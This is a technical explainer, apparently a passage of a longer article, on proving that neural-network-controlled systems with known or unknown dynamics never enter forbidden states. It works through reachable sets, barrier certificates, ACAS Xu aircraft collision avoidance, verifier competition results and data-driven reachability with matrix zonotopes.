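# Can a learned system with unknown dynamics be guaranteed never to enter a forbidden region?

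## Reachable sets, forbidden regions and what a proof needs

Safety verification, a field of control theory and computer science, aims to prove that a system never enters a state its designers have ruled out, such as a car hitting a wall or two aircraft colliding. The usual method is to compute every state the system can reach under its equations of motion and check that none of them is forbidden. This is harder when a neural network controls the system, and harder still when the equations are unknown. The proof must then replace the equations with a limit on the noise, a limit on how abruptly the motion can change, a learned model with a known error, or a statistical assumption.

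Industry mostly relies on simulation and testing instead. These find faults but cannot cover every scenario, so they give no formal guarantee (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021, *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*). Chen and Sankaranarayanan, in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, mention realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a safety violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

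### A car and a wall

Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall. Its *state* at any moment consists of its distance d from the wall in metres and its speed v in metres per second. The *dynamics*, or transition model, are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the action. Here the distance shrinks at the rate v, and the speed falls at whatever rate the brakes produce. Full braking reduces the speed by 5 to 7 metres per second every second, depending on the road. Such variation, which the controller does not choose, is called a *disturbance*.

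A *policy* is the rule that chooses an action from the state, and in most of these systems it is a neural network. The *closed loop* is the policy and the dynamics running together, each affecting the other. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) write the state at step k as x_k = P(x_{k−1}, N(x_{k−1})), where N is the network and P is the "plant", an engineering term for the machine under control. The *forbidden region* is the set of states that the system must never enter. For the car, it contains every state with d below zero.

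The *forward reachable set* contains every state that the closed loop can be in at a given time, over all allowed starting states and disturbances. Suppose the car starts 14 to 16 metres from the wall at 9 to 10 metres per second, and its policy is to brake fully. After one second it is 6.5 to 10.5 metres from the wall and moving at 2 to 5 metres per second. Within another second it has stopped, 4 to 10.2 metres from the wall.

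The *backward reachable set* contains every state from which some allowed trajectory enters the forbidden region. With the brakes at their weakest, a car at speed v needs v²/10 metres to stop, so the backward set contains all states with d less than v²/10. This includes every distance under 10 metres at 10 metres per second, and every distance under 40 metres at 20 metres per second. The car is safe if its forward set never meets the wall or, equivalently, if none of its starting states is in the backward set.

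### Why exact reachable sets are rarely available

The car's reachable set takes a few lines of algebra to compute, but there is provably no general method for richer systems. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) studied hybrid automata in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* These models combine continuous motion with switches between modes, as when a thermostat turns a heater on and off. They found a restricted class for which an algorithm can always decide whether a given state is reachable. The question is still decidable for a finite-state machine with ordinary clocks, but adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause, makes it undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every such machine.

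The proof by Henzinger and colleagues uses two-counter machines, which are toy computers with a numbered list of instructions and two counters. Each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another instruction if a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether it halts. For each program, the proof builds an automaton whose motion imitates the program and reaches a particular state exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that decided reachability for these automata would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

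Schilling and Zimmermann extended the argument to neural controllers. Their network has three inputs and three outputs, one for the current line number and one for each counter, and a single pass through it executes one instruction. The plant only returns the network's output as the next state. Reachability is undecidable even with this simple plant, six hidden layers and one starting state. Chen and Sankaranarayanan note that reachability is also undecidable for nonlinear motion without a network, even without switching.

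These results rule out a universal algorithm, but a particular system may still have a proof. Some of the difficulty comes from cases that depend on exact values, which no physical machine could reproduce. In *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026) consider only claims that stay true under tiny perturbations, which in practice means writing x > 0 instead of x ≥ 0. They show that every true claim of this kind that a hybrid system can reach some set has a proof that a computer can find. A safety claim is the opposite, that the system cannot reach the set.

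### Enclosures that are too big

Verification tools avoid this difficulty by computing a *sound over-approximation*, a set that provably contains the whole reachable set and possibly more. If this set doesn't overlap the forbidden region, neither does the reachable set, so the proof doesn't require knowing the reachable set exactly.

An enclosure that overlaps the forbidden region does not prove that the system is unsafe. Suppose an analyst bounds the distance the car covers in each second by its speed at the start of that second. The bound allows 10 metres in the first second and 5 in the next, a total of 15 metres, which would put the car one metre inside the wall. The real car always stops at least 4 metres short, so the overlap comes from the loose bound. With half-second steps, the same method allows at most 5 + 3.75 + 2.5 + 1.25 = 12.5 metres of travel, which leaves 1.5 metres to spare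 and proves the car safe. The excess of the enclosure over the true reachable set is called *conservatism*, and it can make a safe system impossible to prove safe.

An enclosure that touches the forbidden region therefore does not prove the system either safe or unsafe. Proving it unsafe requires an actual trajectory into the region, which an enclosure does not provide. Chen and Sankaranarayanan give the example of an algorithm that controls an insulin pump for patients with type 1 diabetes. For one setting of the algorithm, the enclosure proved that the modelled patient's blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours. For another setting, it could not prove this, which may mean that the setting is dangerous or only that the enclosure was too wide.

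### Two routes to a proof

A tool can build an enclosure in small time steps. It encloses all states the system can occupy during the first short interval, applies the dynamics to that set to enclose the next interval, and repeats this up to a chosen time limit, the horizon. The sets are often represented as *zonotopes*, which a computer can store and transform efficiently. A zonotope is a centrally symmetric convex set with a centre c and generator vectors g₁, …, g_p. It contains every point c + α₁g₁ + … + α_p g_p with each α between −1 and 1. The tool applies a linear map to a zonotope by mapping its centre and generators, and adds two zonotopes by adding their centres and joining their lists of generators. For linear dynamics, each step is Ω_i = e^{Aδ}Ω_{i−1} ⊕ V, where the matrix e^{Aδ} moves the previous set forward by a time δ and the set V accounts for everything the disturbances can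 do in that time.

According to Chen and Sankaranarayanan, such tools can handle more than a billion state variables for linear systems, hundreds for linear systems that switch between modes, and tens for nonlinear ones. The proofs mostly hold only up to the time horizon. This is enough for a braking manoeuvre, since the car is at rest after two seconds, but a system that runs indefinitely needs a proof that covers all future time.

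The other route dispenses with the clock. An *invariant set* is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If such a set contains all the starting states and no forbidden ones, the system is safe for all time. Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, gave a way to exhibit a set of this kind without computing any reachable states. Their *barrier certificate* is a function B that assigns a number to each state x and meets three conditions, where f(x, w) is the rate at which the state changes under the disturbance w:

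- B(x) > 0 at every forbidden state;
- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state;
- (∂B/∂x) · f(x, w) ≤ 0 wherever B(x) = 0, for every allowed w, so that B is not rising when it stands at zero.

Along any trajectory, B starts at or below zero and cannot rise above it. B is positive at every forbidden state, so no trajectory reaches one.

For the car, B = v²/10 − d works. It is positive whenever d is negative, and its highest value among the starting states is 10 − 14 = −4. If the braking deceleration is a m/s², B changes at the rate v(1 − a/5), which is zero or negative whenever a is at least 5. The same function works for any policy that brakes fully whenever B is zero or more. The proof doesn't depend on what the policy does farther from the wall, which helps when the policy is a network with thousands of weights.

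The hard part is finding B. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) notes that in discrete time, a barrier certificate exists exactly when the system is safe. If the system is safe, a function equal to 0 on the reachable set and 1 everywhere else is a barrier certificate. Writing that function down requires the reachable set, so in practice people search among functions of a manageable form. Prajna and Jadbabaie searched among polynomials, using convex optimisation. More recent work trains a neural network to serve as B. A network trained on sampled states may break the conditions between the samples, so the usual procedure is to train a candidate, check it with a separate verifier, and train again if the check fails. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and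 colleagues (2026) combine training and verification. They pass whole zonotopes through the network during training and score the worst value in each, so a training loss of zero proves that the network meets the conditions.

All of these methods use f. On ice, the car's brakes might slow it by only 3 metres per second every second. B would then rise at the rate 0.4v, and the certificate would be invalid. Step-by-step enclosure also depends on f, because each step uses it to compute the next set.

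### Three grades of guarantee

Researchers use "safe" for promises of very different strength. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) distinguish these promises using a constraint function c that is positive when the system breaks the rule. For the car, c could be −d.

A *hard guarantee* is a proof, under stated assumptions, that c ≤ 0 at every time step for every allowed starting state and disturbance, so no allowed trajectory enters the forbidden region. Barrier certificates and enclosures, as described so far, are meant to provide this level of guarantee.

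A *probabilistic guarantee* says that c ≤ 0 with probability at least p. The same p gives a much weaker guarantee if it applies to each step rather than to a whole run. A car that avoids the wall with probability 0.999 at each step, independently of the other steps, gets through 1,000 steps without hitting it only about 37% of the time. Barrier certificates can also provide probabilistic guarantees. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* uses them to derive an upper bound on the probability that a trajectory ever reaches the unsafe set.

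An *average-cost guarantee* limits the expected total of c, or another cost, over a run. Much of safe reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error, provides this kind of guarantee. A policy that satisfies a constraint in expectation may still visit unsafe states. For example, a policy that has ten collisions in one run and none in the next 9,999 meets a limit of one collision per thousand runs on average. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a mobile robot, for which a soft constraint limits the number of crashes per trajectory, while a hard constraint requires that the robot never crash into a pedestrian.

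According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), hard guarantees require accurate models and a tolerance for conservatism, and they suit cases where a single violation is catastrophic. When the dynamics are unknown, there is no accurate model to use.

### Why data alone cannot suffice

Measurements cannot replace the equations, however many there are. A system whose state is a single number shows why. Let the closed loop follow the rule x′ = 0.5x, where x′ is the next state, and let the forbidden region begin at 2. An engineer who does not know the rule tries every starting point from −1 to 1 at intervals of 0.01 and records the next state each time, without noise. All 201 observations lie on a straight line, with each next state half the current state, so the system appears safe.

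Suppose the rule also has a narrow triangular spike between the neighbouring samples at 0.30 and 0.31. The spike is centred on 0.305, with height 3 and width 0.005, so all 201 observations still fit. A system that starts at 0.61, one of the sampled points, moves to 0.305, just as the engineer observed. But its next state is 0.1525 + 3, or about 3.15, well past the limit.

A narrower spike could still fit between the points of a finer grid. Random sampling does not solve the problem either, because 201 points drawn at random from the interval would all miss this spike about 60% of the time, and no finite number would bring that chance to zero. Martin and Allgöwer (2021), in *Data-driven system analysis of nonlinear systems using polynomial approximation*, state more generally that without a bound on its rate of variation, an unknown function could take arbitrarily large values arbitrarily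 close to a sample, so the data permit no conclusion about any unseen point.

The spike climbs 3 units over half its width, 0.0025, so its slope is about 1,200. A *Lipschitz constant* is an upper limit on how fast a function's output can change per unit change of its input. If the engineer knows that 2 is a valid Lipschitz constant for the system, the spike is impossible. Every unsampled point lies within 0.005 of a sample, so its output lies within 2 × 0.005 = 0.01 of that sample's output. The recorded outputs run from −0.5 to 0.5, so the true outputs must lie between −0.51 and 0.51. The interval from −1 to 1 is then an invariant set, so the system never reaches 2 from any starting point in the interval.

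The engineer gets a hard guarantee without learning the system's equation, and the guarantee does not need a tight constant. At this spacing, a limit of 100 would still work, because 0.5 + 100 × 0.005 = 1, which keeps the next state inside the interval. A limit of 1,200 would require samples about 0.0008 apart.

But the constant did not come from the samples. Two neighbouring outputs more than 0.02 apart would rule out a value of 2, but samples cannot confirm any value, because the output may change faster where no samples were taken. Obtaining a trustworthy constant is a separate problem. If the assumed value is wrong, the proof fails, even if all the observations used in it are consistent with that value.

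Some methods settle for a weaker conclusion so that they can assume less. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, consider random systems that can be run but whose equations, noise distribution and Lipschitz constant are all unknown. They judge guarantees over many steps to be generally infeasible for such systems. They guarantee, with high confidence, only that the system will probably stay safe for the next step from all but a small fraction of the safe states. The spike covers a quarter of one per cent of the interval, so it could lie within that exempted fraction. Even this result assumes that the samples are drawn independently from the same distribution that is used to measure the fraction.

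Brunke and colleagues observe that a proof of safety can draw only on the assumptions made about the system when setting up the problem. When the dynamics are unknown, every guarantee therefore requires an assumption as well as data, and methods differ in which assumption they add. The assumption may be that the system is linear with bounded noise, that its output changes no faster than a given rate, or that a learned model's error stays within a given bound. It may also be statistical, as in conformal prediction, which sets error bounds from trajectories held out of training and assumes that future trajectories resemble them.

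## A neural controller with known dynamics: aircraft collision avoidance

A safety proof is easiest when engineers can write down the equations of motion and only the policy comes from training. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it takes the position and speed of a nearby aircraft (the intruder) and gives its own aircraft (the ownship) one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn or strong right turn.

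The original controller looks up its advisories in tables that take up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft electronics, according to Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks, which together take up about 3 megabytes, to imitate the tables. There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine ranges). Each network has six layers of 50 neurons. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs a score for each of the five advisories, and the controller issues the advisory with the lowest score.

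### A correct network and a safe flight

A verification tool can check whether the output of one network, taken on its own, meets some condition for every input in a given range. For example, it can check whether the network ever outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, but it is decidable, unlike closed-loop reachability.

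VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for network verifiers, includes ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 questions. Early tools took from seconds to days per question and left some unfinished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

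Neither result shows whether the aircraft will collide. A collision depends on a sequence of advisories, so a network could satisfy all ten properties and still turn the ownship back and forth until it is too late to avoid one. Conversely, a violated property may concern a situation that never arises in flight. Clavière and colleagues add that it is usually impossible to write a complete specification for a network trained on examples, because the examples define its behaviour only at isolated points. They instead verify the closed loop, where the requirement is simply that the two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other.

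### One control cycle

Clavière and colleagues represent the possible states as boxes. A box gives an interval for each state variable and carries the advisory currently in force. One cycle covers one second of flight:

1. They apply the flight equations to the box, using the turn rate of the current advisory. This produces a box that contains every state during the whole second, and a tighter one for the states at its end.
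2. They pick the network that belongs to the current advisory, convert the starting box into ranges for the five inputs, and compute a lower and an upper bound for each score.
3. They list every advisory that could have the lowest score, given those bounds, and attach each one to a copy of the end-of-second box.
4. They check whether the whole-second box touches the collision circle.
5. They repeat the cycle from the new boxes until the intruder has left sensor range.

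If the true state is in one of the boxes at the start of a cycle, it is also in one at the end, because step 1 encloses the motion and step 3 includes whichever advisory the network gives. By induction, the boxes contain every reachable state.

Step 1 has to cover the whole second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 700 and 600 feet per second close 1,300 feet in that time, more than the 1,000-foot width of the collision circle, so a tool that checked only their positions at each full second could miss a collision. Clavière and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis of ACAS Xu for this reason.

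The number of boxes can grow quickly. If all five advisories were possible at every step, one box would become 25 after two seconds and nearly ten million after ten. To prevent this, the procedure merges nearby boxes with the same advisory whenever there are more than five boxes in total. The merged box is larger than the two it replaces, so the enclosure becomes looser.

### Linear bounds and lost dependencies

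Step 2 requires bounds on a network's output over a range of inputs. Each neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and applies max(0, z), known as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The simplest method passes an interval through each layer. It is fast, but it does not account for how the controller's output depends on the state.

A system with one state variable and one neuron shows how a proof can fail when a tool ignores the dependence of the control u on the state x. Let x lie between 1 and 2, let the controller choose u = −2·max(0, x−1), and let the next state be x′ = x + 0.1u. x′ must stay below 1.9. Over this range, u lies between −2 and 0. If a tool combines every x with every u, the lowest next state is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the highest is 2 + 0 = 2.0. The proof fails because the interval [0.8, 2.0] includes 1.9.

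The value 2.0 requires x = 2 and u = 0 together, but at x = 2 the controller always chooses u = −2. Since x − 1 is never negative here, u equals −2(x−1), and substituting this into the equation gives x′ = 0.8x + 0.2. The next state therefore lies in [1.0, 1.8], which proves that the system avoids 1.9. The error from treating x and u as independent is called the dependency problem, and it grows over time. After ten steps, treating them as independent gives [−1.0, 2.0], while substituting for u gives about [1.0, 1.11].

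Substitution was easy because the neuron behaved linearly over the whole range. If x can start anywhere between 0.5 and 2, the neuron's input z = x − 1 runs from −0.5 to 1 and the ReLU bends at zero. CROWN, a widely used family of methods, handles this by enclosing the ReLU between two straight lines. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number h, then

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l)

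for any slope α between 0 and 1. With α = 1, these lines give x′ ≤ 0.8x + 0.2 and x′ ≥ (13x + 1)/15, so x′ lies in [0.5, 1.8], which is the exact range. With α = 0, the upper bound is only x′ ≤ x, which allows 2.0, and the proof fails again. The choice of slope can therefore decide whether a proof succeeds. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2026, adjusts its bounds by gradient ascent. If they are still too loose, it splits the problem into cases, for example one in which a neuron's input is negative and one in which it is positive. Within each case that neuron is exactly linear.

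In a network with many layers, the method combines the lines layer by layer into two linear functions of the network's input that bound its output from below and above. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, insert these functions into known linear dynamics and then find the highest and lowest next state over the current set. Their method was five times less conservative and 150 times faster than an earlier one that used a more computationally demanding kind of optimisation.

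Dependencies between variables can also be lost when one tool passes a set to another. Many programs for differential equations describe sets by Taylor models, which are polynomials with an added error interval, while many network verifiers use zonotopes. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, point out that each conversion loses some of these dependencies, and that the resulting error soon makes the enclosure useless. Their method converts the linear part of the polynomial into a zonotope exactly and puts a box around the rest. When converting back, it keeps the old polynomial for the state and updates only the control inputs. With this change, their tool became the first to analyse every problem in that year's competition for neural-network control systems.

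### Closed-loop results

In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) studied VerticalCAS, a simplified system loosely based on an early prototype of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. VerticalCAS tells a pilot to climb or descend. It has nine advisories and nine small networks, one for each previous advisory. The forbidden region contains all states in which the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically when they lose horizontal separation.

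They divided the states into 3.65 million cells. For each cell, they used the verifier Reluplex to find every advisory the network could give inside it, which took 32.8 million queries and 175 hours of processor time. Starting 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, they computed which cells the aircraft could reach in each following second. None of the reachable cells overlapped the forbidden region, so the system was safe under the assumptions.

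One of those assumptions was that a pilot following an advisory accelerates at no more than a third of g, the acceleration due to gravity. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed up to half of g, the reachable set overlapped the forbidden region and the proof failed. It also failed if the pilot could respond up to three seconds late. An ownship just below the intruder might be advised to descend but keep climbing until it was above the intruder. The system would then switch its advice to "climb" just as the pilot began to descend. This could repeat until the aircraft nearly collided. A rule that prevents the system from reversing its advice more than once restored the proof.

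Clavière and colleagues applied their box method to ACAS Xu. They placed both aircraft at the same altitude, which leaves five of the 45 networks in use, and fixed the speeds at 700 and 600 feet per second. The intruder first appears 8,000 feet away. They divided its possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 boxes. When the proof failed for a box, they split it into eight smaller ones, up to twice. After about 12 days of computation, they had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe, and the other 9.7% remained undecided. The proven share was lowest, around 75%, when the intruder approached from ahead and to one side.

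*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) concludes that an early prototype of the networks is not safe. The analysis works backwards from collisions using rounded states. The paper also lists an encounter second by second. Over eleven seconds of that encounter, the distance between the aircraft falls from about 4,208 to 1,787 feet, while the advice changes from weak right to strong right. This doesn't contradict the 90.3% result, because the aircraft still have between 16 and 5 seconds before they lose vertical separation, so the controller is using networks that Clavière and colleagues left out.

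ARCH-COMP, a friendly annual competition, compares tools for closed-loop problems and has a category for neural-network control systems. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) describes better results than the year before and speed-ups of up to ten times on some problems. Five tools took part in 2025 and four in 2026 (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach). The 2026 competition had 12 benchmarks.

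### Control problems at VNN-COMP 2026

VNN-COMP tests tools on networks alone, so a closed loop can enter the competition only if someone builds the dynamics into the network, as the cersyve benchmark does. Each of its 12 networks combines a controller, the system's dynamics, the safety constraints and a neural safety certificate, which works like the barrier certificates described earlier. The tool must prove, for every state in a bounded region, that the states the certificate marks as safe satisfy the constraints and that a system starting in this safe set stays there. The set is then invariant, so the guarantee has no time limit.

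Three tools solved all 12 problems, finding six certificates valid and six invalid. The systems have only two to six state variables, while some image classifiers in the same competition have 3,072 inputs. The cersyve networks use only linear layers and ReLUs, so they are piecewise linear. If the real dynamics are curved, the proof applies only to a piecewise-linear approximation of them.

Other control benchmarks test narrower properties. LinearizeNN tests whether the output of a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images stays within a set margin of a simpler linear controller's output. Nine tools solved all 60 of its problems. Another benchmark has 50 problems on adaptive cruise control, and in LSNC-ReLU a trained network replaces the equations of a quadrotor.

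### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Ladner and colleagues list the following totals for the 3,373 problems in the main track.

| Tool | Problems solved | Incorrect answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---:|---:|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
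| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| n2v | 1,677 | 0 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

The last column combines faults of different severity, such as false proofs of safety, which are dangerous, and badly written counterexamples, which are mostly a nuisance. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT's 94 errors came from two benchmarks unrelated to control. On the ACAS Xu problems, the organisers penalised Agate 46 times, ACT three times and nnenum once.

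A tool with a zero in the table may still be unsound. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, so a false proof receives no penalty if nobody finds one. SobolBox, for example, searches for violations by sampling and optimisation, and its developer acknowledges that its "safe" answers are not proofs. It gave 115 such answers on ACAS Xu without a penalty. Two benchmarks address this gap with problems whose answers the designers already know, including some with counterexamples that are hard to find. In the longer term, the organisers want to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. This would matter even more for tools like Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

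### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In 32-bit arithmetic, a computer keeps about seven significant digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Doing the subtraction before adding the 1 gives 1. So two processors that add a neuron's inputs in different orders can get different outputs from the same network.

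Suppose a proof shows that in some region the score for "clear of conflict" exceeds the score for "strong left" by at least 0.0000001. The controller picks the advisory with the lowest score, so the proof rules out "clear of conflict" there. But if rounding on the aircraft's computer can change a score by 0.000001, the controller may pick "clear of conflict" anyway. The aircraft would then fly straight when the enclosure contains only turns, and the rest of the proof would no longer apply. An analyst can prevent this by treating an advisory as possible whenever its score is within the rounding error of the lowest, which makes the enclosure larger.

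Rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic can also undermine the guarantee. If it rounds an upper bound down, the enclosure may leave out a reachable state, so a careful tool rounds upper bounds up and lower bounds down. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description of the verifier PyRAT as sound under floating-point arithmetic. The 2026 description limits this claim to ordinary processors, and that year the team entered PyRAT on a machine with a graphics processor.

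Julian and Kochenderfer encountered a harmless error of this type in a test problem about a car climbing a hill. Reluplex reported three actions that the network gives only at points just outside the cells being checked. This was harmless because extra actions can only enlarge the enclosure. Missing an action is dangerous, and this happened once in 344,127 actions when the researchers used 100 random samples per cell instead of a verifier.

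Rounding also complicates the checking of counterexamples. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated a problem's constraints by a small tolerance. This could turn a safe problem into an unsafe one, so two contradictory answers might both count as correct. In 2026, the input had to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers ran the network on it with fixed software. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was accepted, and the organisers could penalise any tool that had claimed a proof. If it violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample got its points, but tools that had claimed a proof were not penalised.

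Contradictory answers still occur. On the 50 cruise-control problems, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one problem received both answers, yet none of the three tools lost points, probably because of the tolerance rule. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run is also subject to rounding and cannot settle such borderline cases for exact arithmetic.

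### The aircraft, the sensors and the other pilot

Even a flawless proof applies only to the modelled aircraft. Clavière and colleagues assume that both aircraft keep a constant speed and that the ownship starts turning at the new rate the instant an advisory takes effect, which they admit is not quite realistic. An analyst can allow for errors in the equations by enlarging the reachable set at each step, but this makes the analysis more conservative. In the hill-climbing problem, Julian and Kochenderfer could prove that the car reaches the top with disturbances of up to 0.25 on a control input that runs from −1 to 1. In simulations with the worst disturbance at every step, the car still reached the top with disturbances of up to 0.5.

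The model also gives the networks the intruder's exact position and speed, which a real aircraft estimates from radar, cameras and radio signals. The method of Everett and colleagues can account for measurement errors with known limits by widening the range of inputs to the network. Someone must still establish those limits, and a faulty sensor's errors may exceed them.

The intruder's behaviour is the hardest to guarantee, because the ownship does not control it. Julian and Kochenderfer assume that the intruder flies level, and Clavière and colleagues that it flies straight. An intruder travelling at 600 feet per second and turning at 3 degrees per second, the rate of a strong turn in ACAS Xu, would be about 1,500 feet from its straight path after ten seconds. An analyst could treat the turn as a disturbance, but the intruder might turn either way, so the enclosure would be about 3,000 feet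 wide, three times the width of the collision circle.

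## An unknown linear system with bounded noise: sets of models consistent with the data

The ACAS Xu proofs needed the aircraft's equations of motion. Suppose instead that an engineer knows only that a machine is linear and that its noise never exceeds a stated limit. Linear means that the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action, plus the noise. The engineer doesn't know the weights but has recordings of the machine in operation.

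The usual approach, system identification, fits the weights to the recordings and uses the best fit as the model. Noise in the recordings makes the fit slightly wrong, so a safety proof about the fitted model may not hold for the machine. Set-membership identification keeps every model that could have produced the recordings within the noise limit. The true model is one of them, so a proof that covers them all also covers the machine. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes* (Alanwar, Koch and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to compute reachable sets without a known model. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (Alanwar, Koch and colleagues, 2021) makes the sets tighter and extends the method to other kinds of system.

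### One unknown weight

Let the state be a single number that follows x′ = ax + w, where a is unknown and the noise w lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The engineer has two observations:

- From 1, the system moved to 0.85. So a = 0.85 − w, which lies between 0.75 and 0.95.
- From 2, it moved to 1.55. So 2a lies between 1.45 and 1.65, and a lies between 0.725 and 0.825.

Only values from 0.75 to 0.825 fit both observations. If the system starts between 0.9 and 1.1, the lowest possible next state is 0.75 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.575 and the highest is 0.825 × 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.0075. One step later, the state lies between about 0.331 and 0.931.

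Suppose the forbidden region begins at 1.2. The system never reaches it, because the interval from −0.6 to 1.1 is an invariant set for every allowed a and w. The highest state that can follow a state in this interval is 1.0075, and the lowest is −0.595.

The second observation makes this proof possible. With the first alone, a could be as high as 0.95, and the upper limit of the enclosure would rise from 1.1 to 1.145, 1.188 and then 1.228, which is inside the forbidden region.

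### Many unknown weights

With several states and actions, the system follows

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k),

where x is the list of states, u the list of actions, and A and B are matrices of unknown weights. Five states and one action give 30 weights. Suppose the recordings contain T transitions from one state to the next. The engineer puts the states before each transition into the columns of a matrix X₋, the actions into U₋ and the states after each transition into X₊. If W₋ holds the unknown noise and D is X₋ stacked on top of U₋, then

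X₊ − W₋ = [A B] D.

Let H be a right inverse of D, a matrix for which DH is the identity. Multiplying both sides by H gives [A B] = (X₊ − W₋)H. The engineer does not know W₋, but it belongs to the set M_w of all noise matrices within the limit. The true weights therefore belong to

M_Σ = (X₊ − M_w) H.

This set is a *matrix zonotope*, a zonotope whose centre and generators are matrices. It has one generator for each noise direction in each transition.

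A right inverse exists only if D has full row rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many transitions as there are states and actions together, and the engineer can check the rank from the data. D can lack full row rank even with plenty of data. Suppose a one-state machine always ran under the policy u = −0.5x, and its next state was always about 0.8x. The weights a = 0.8 and b = 0 fit the data, but so do a = 1 and b = 0.4. The engineer must vary the action independently of the state to tell them apart.

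### Propagating every model at once

The next step applies every model in the set to every state the system might be in:

R̂_{k+1} = M_Σ(R̂_k × U_k) ⊕ Z_w.

R̂_k is the enclosure at step k, U_k the set of allowed actions, and Z_w the set of possible noise values. The enclosure at step 0 is the set of starting states.

As with the aircraft, induction shows that R̂_k contains the true state at every step k. If the true state at step k is in R̂_k, then the next state is in R̂_{k+1}, because the true weights are in M_Σ, the action is in U_k and the noise is in Z_w.

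Since this argument does not involve the policy, the enclosure holds for any neural network whose actions stay in U_k. However, it has the dependency problem described earlier, because it combines every state with every action. A safety layer for reinforcement learning uses the same sets to check individual actions while the system runs.

Multiplying the two sets also adds conservatism. In the scalar example, a = 0.7875 + 0.0375β and x = 1 + 0.1α, with α and β between −1 and 1, so their product contains the term 0.00375αβ. A zonotope cannot represent the product of two coefficients, so the method replaces αβ with an independent coefficient. This lowers the minimum of ax from 0.675 to 0.6675. Alanwar and colleagues describe the multiplication as exact, but Xie, Raimondo and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Optimal Input Design*, point out that it gives only an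 enclosure. The containment proof still holds because the enclosure contains every possible product.

### Removing models that do not fit

The formula for M_Σ also includes some models that contradict the data. Alanwar and colleagues use the pseudoinverse, a standard right inverse. In the scalar example, it gives the second observation twice the weight of the first. The centre is 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 1.55 = 0.79 and the generators are 0.02 and 0.04, so the formula gives a range for a of 0.73 to 0.85, which is wider than the exact range of 0.75 to 0.825.

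The extra values appear because the formula lets the two noise terms vary independently. But the same a must fit both observations, so 0.85 − w₁ must be half of 1.55 − w₂, which gives w₂ = 2w₁ − 0.15. Since both terms are between −0.1 and 0.1, w₁ must be at least 0.025, and a is again between 0.75 and 0.825.

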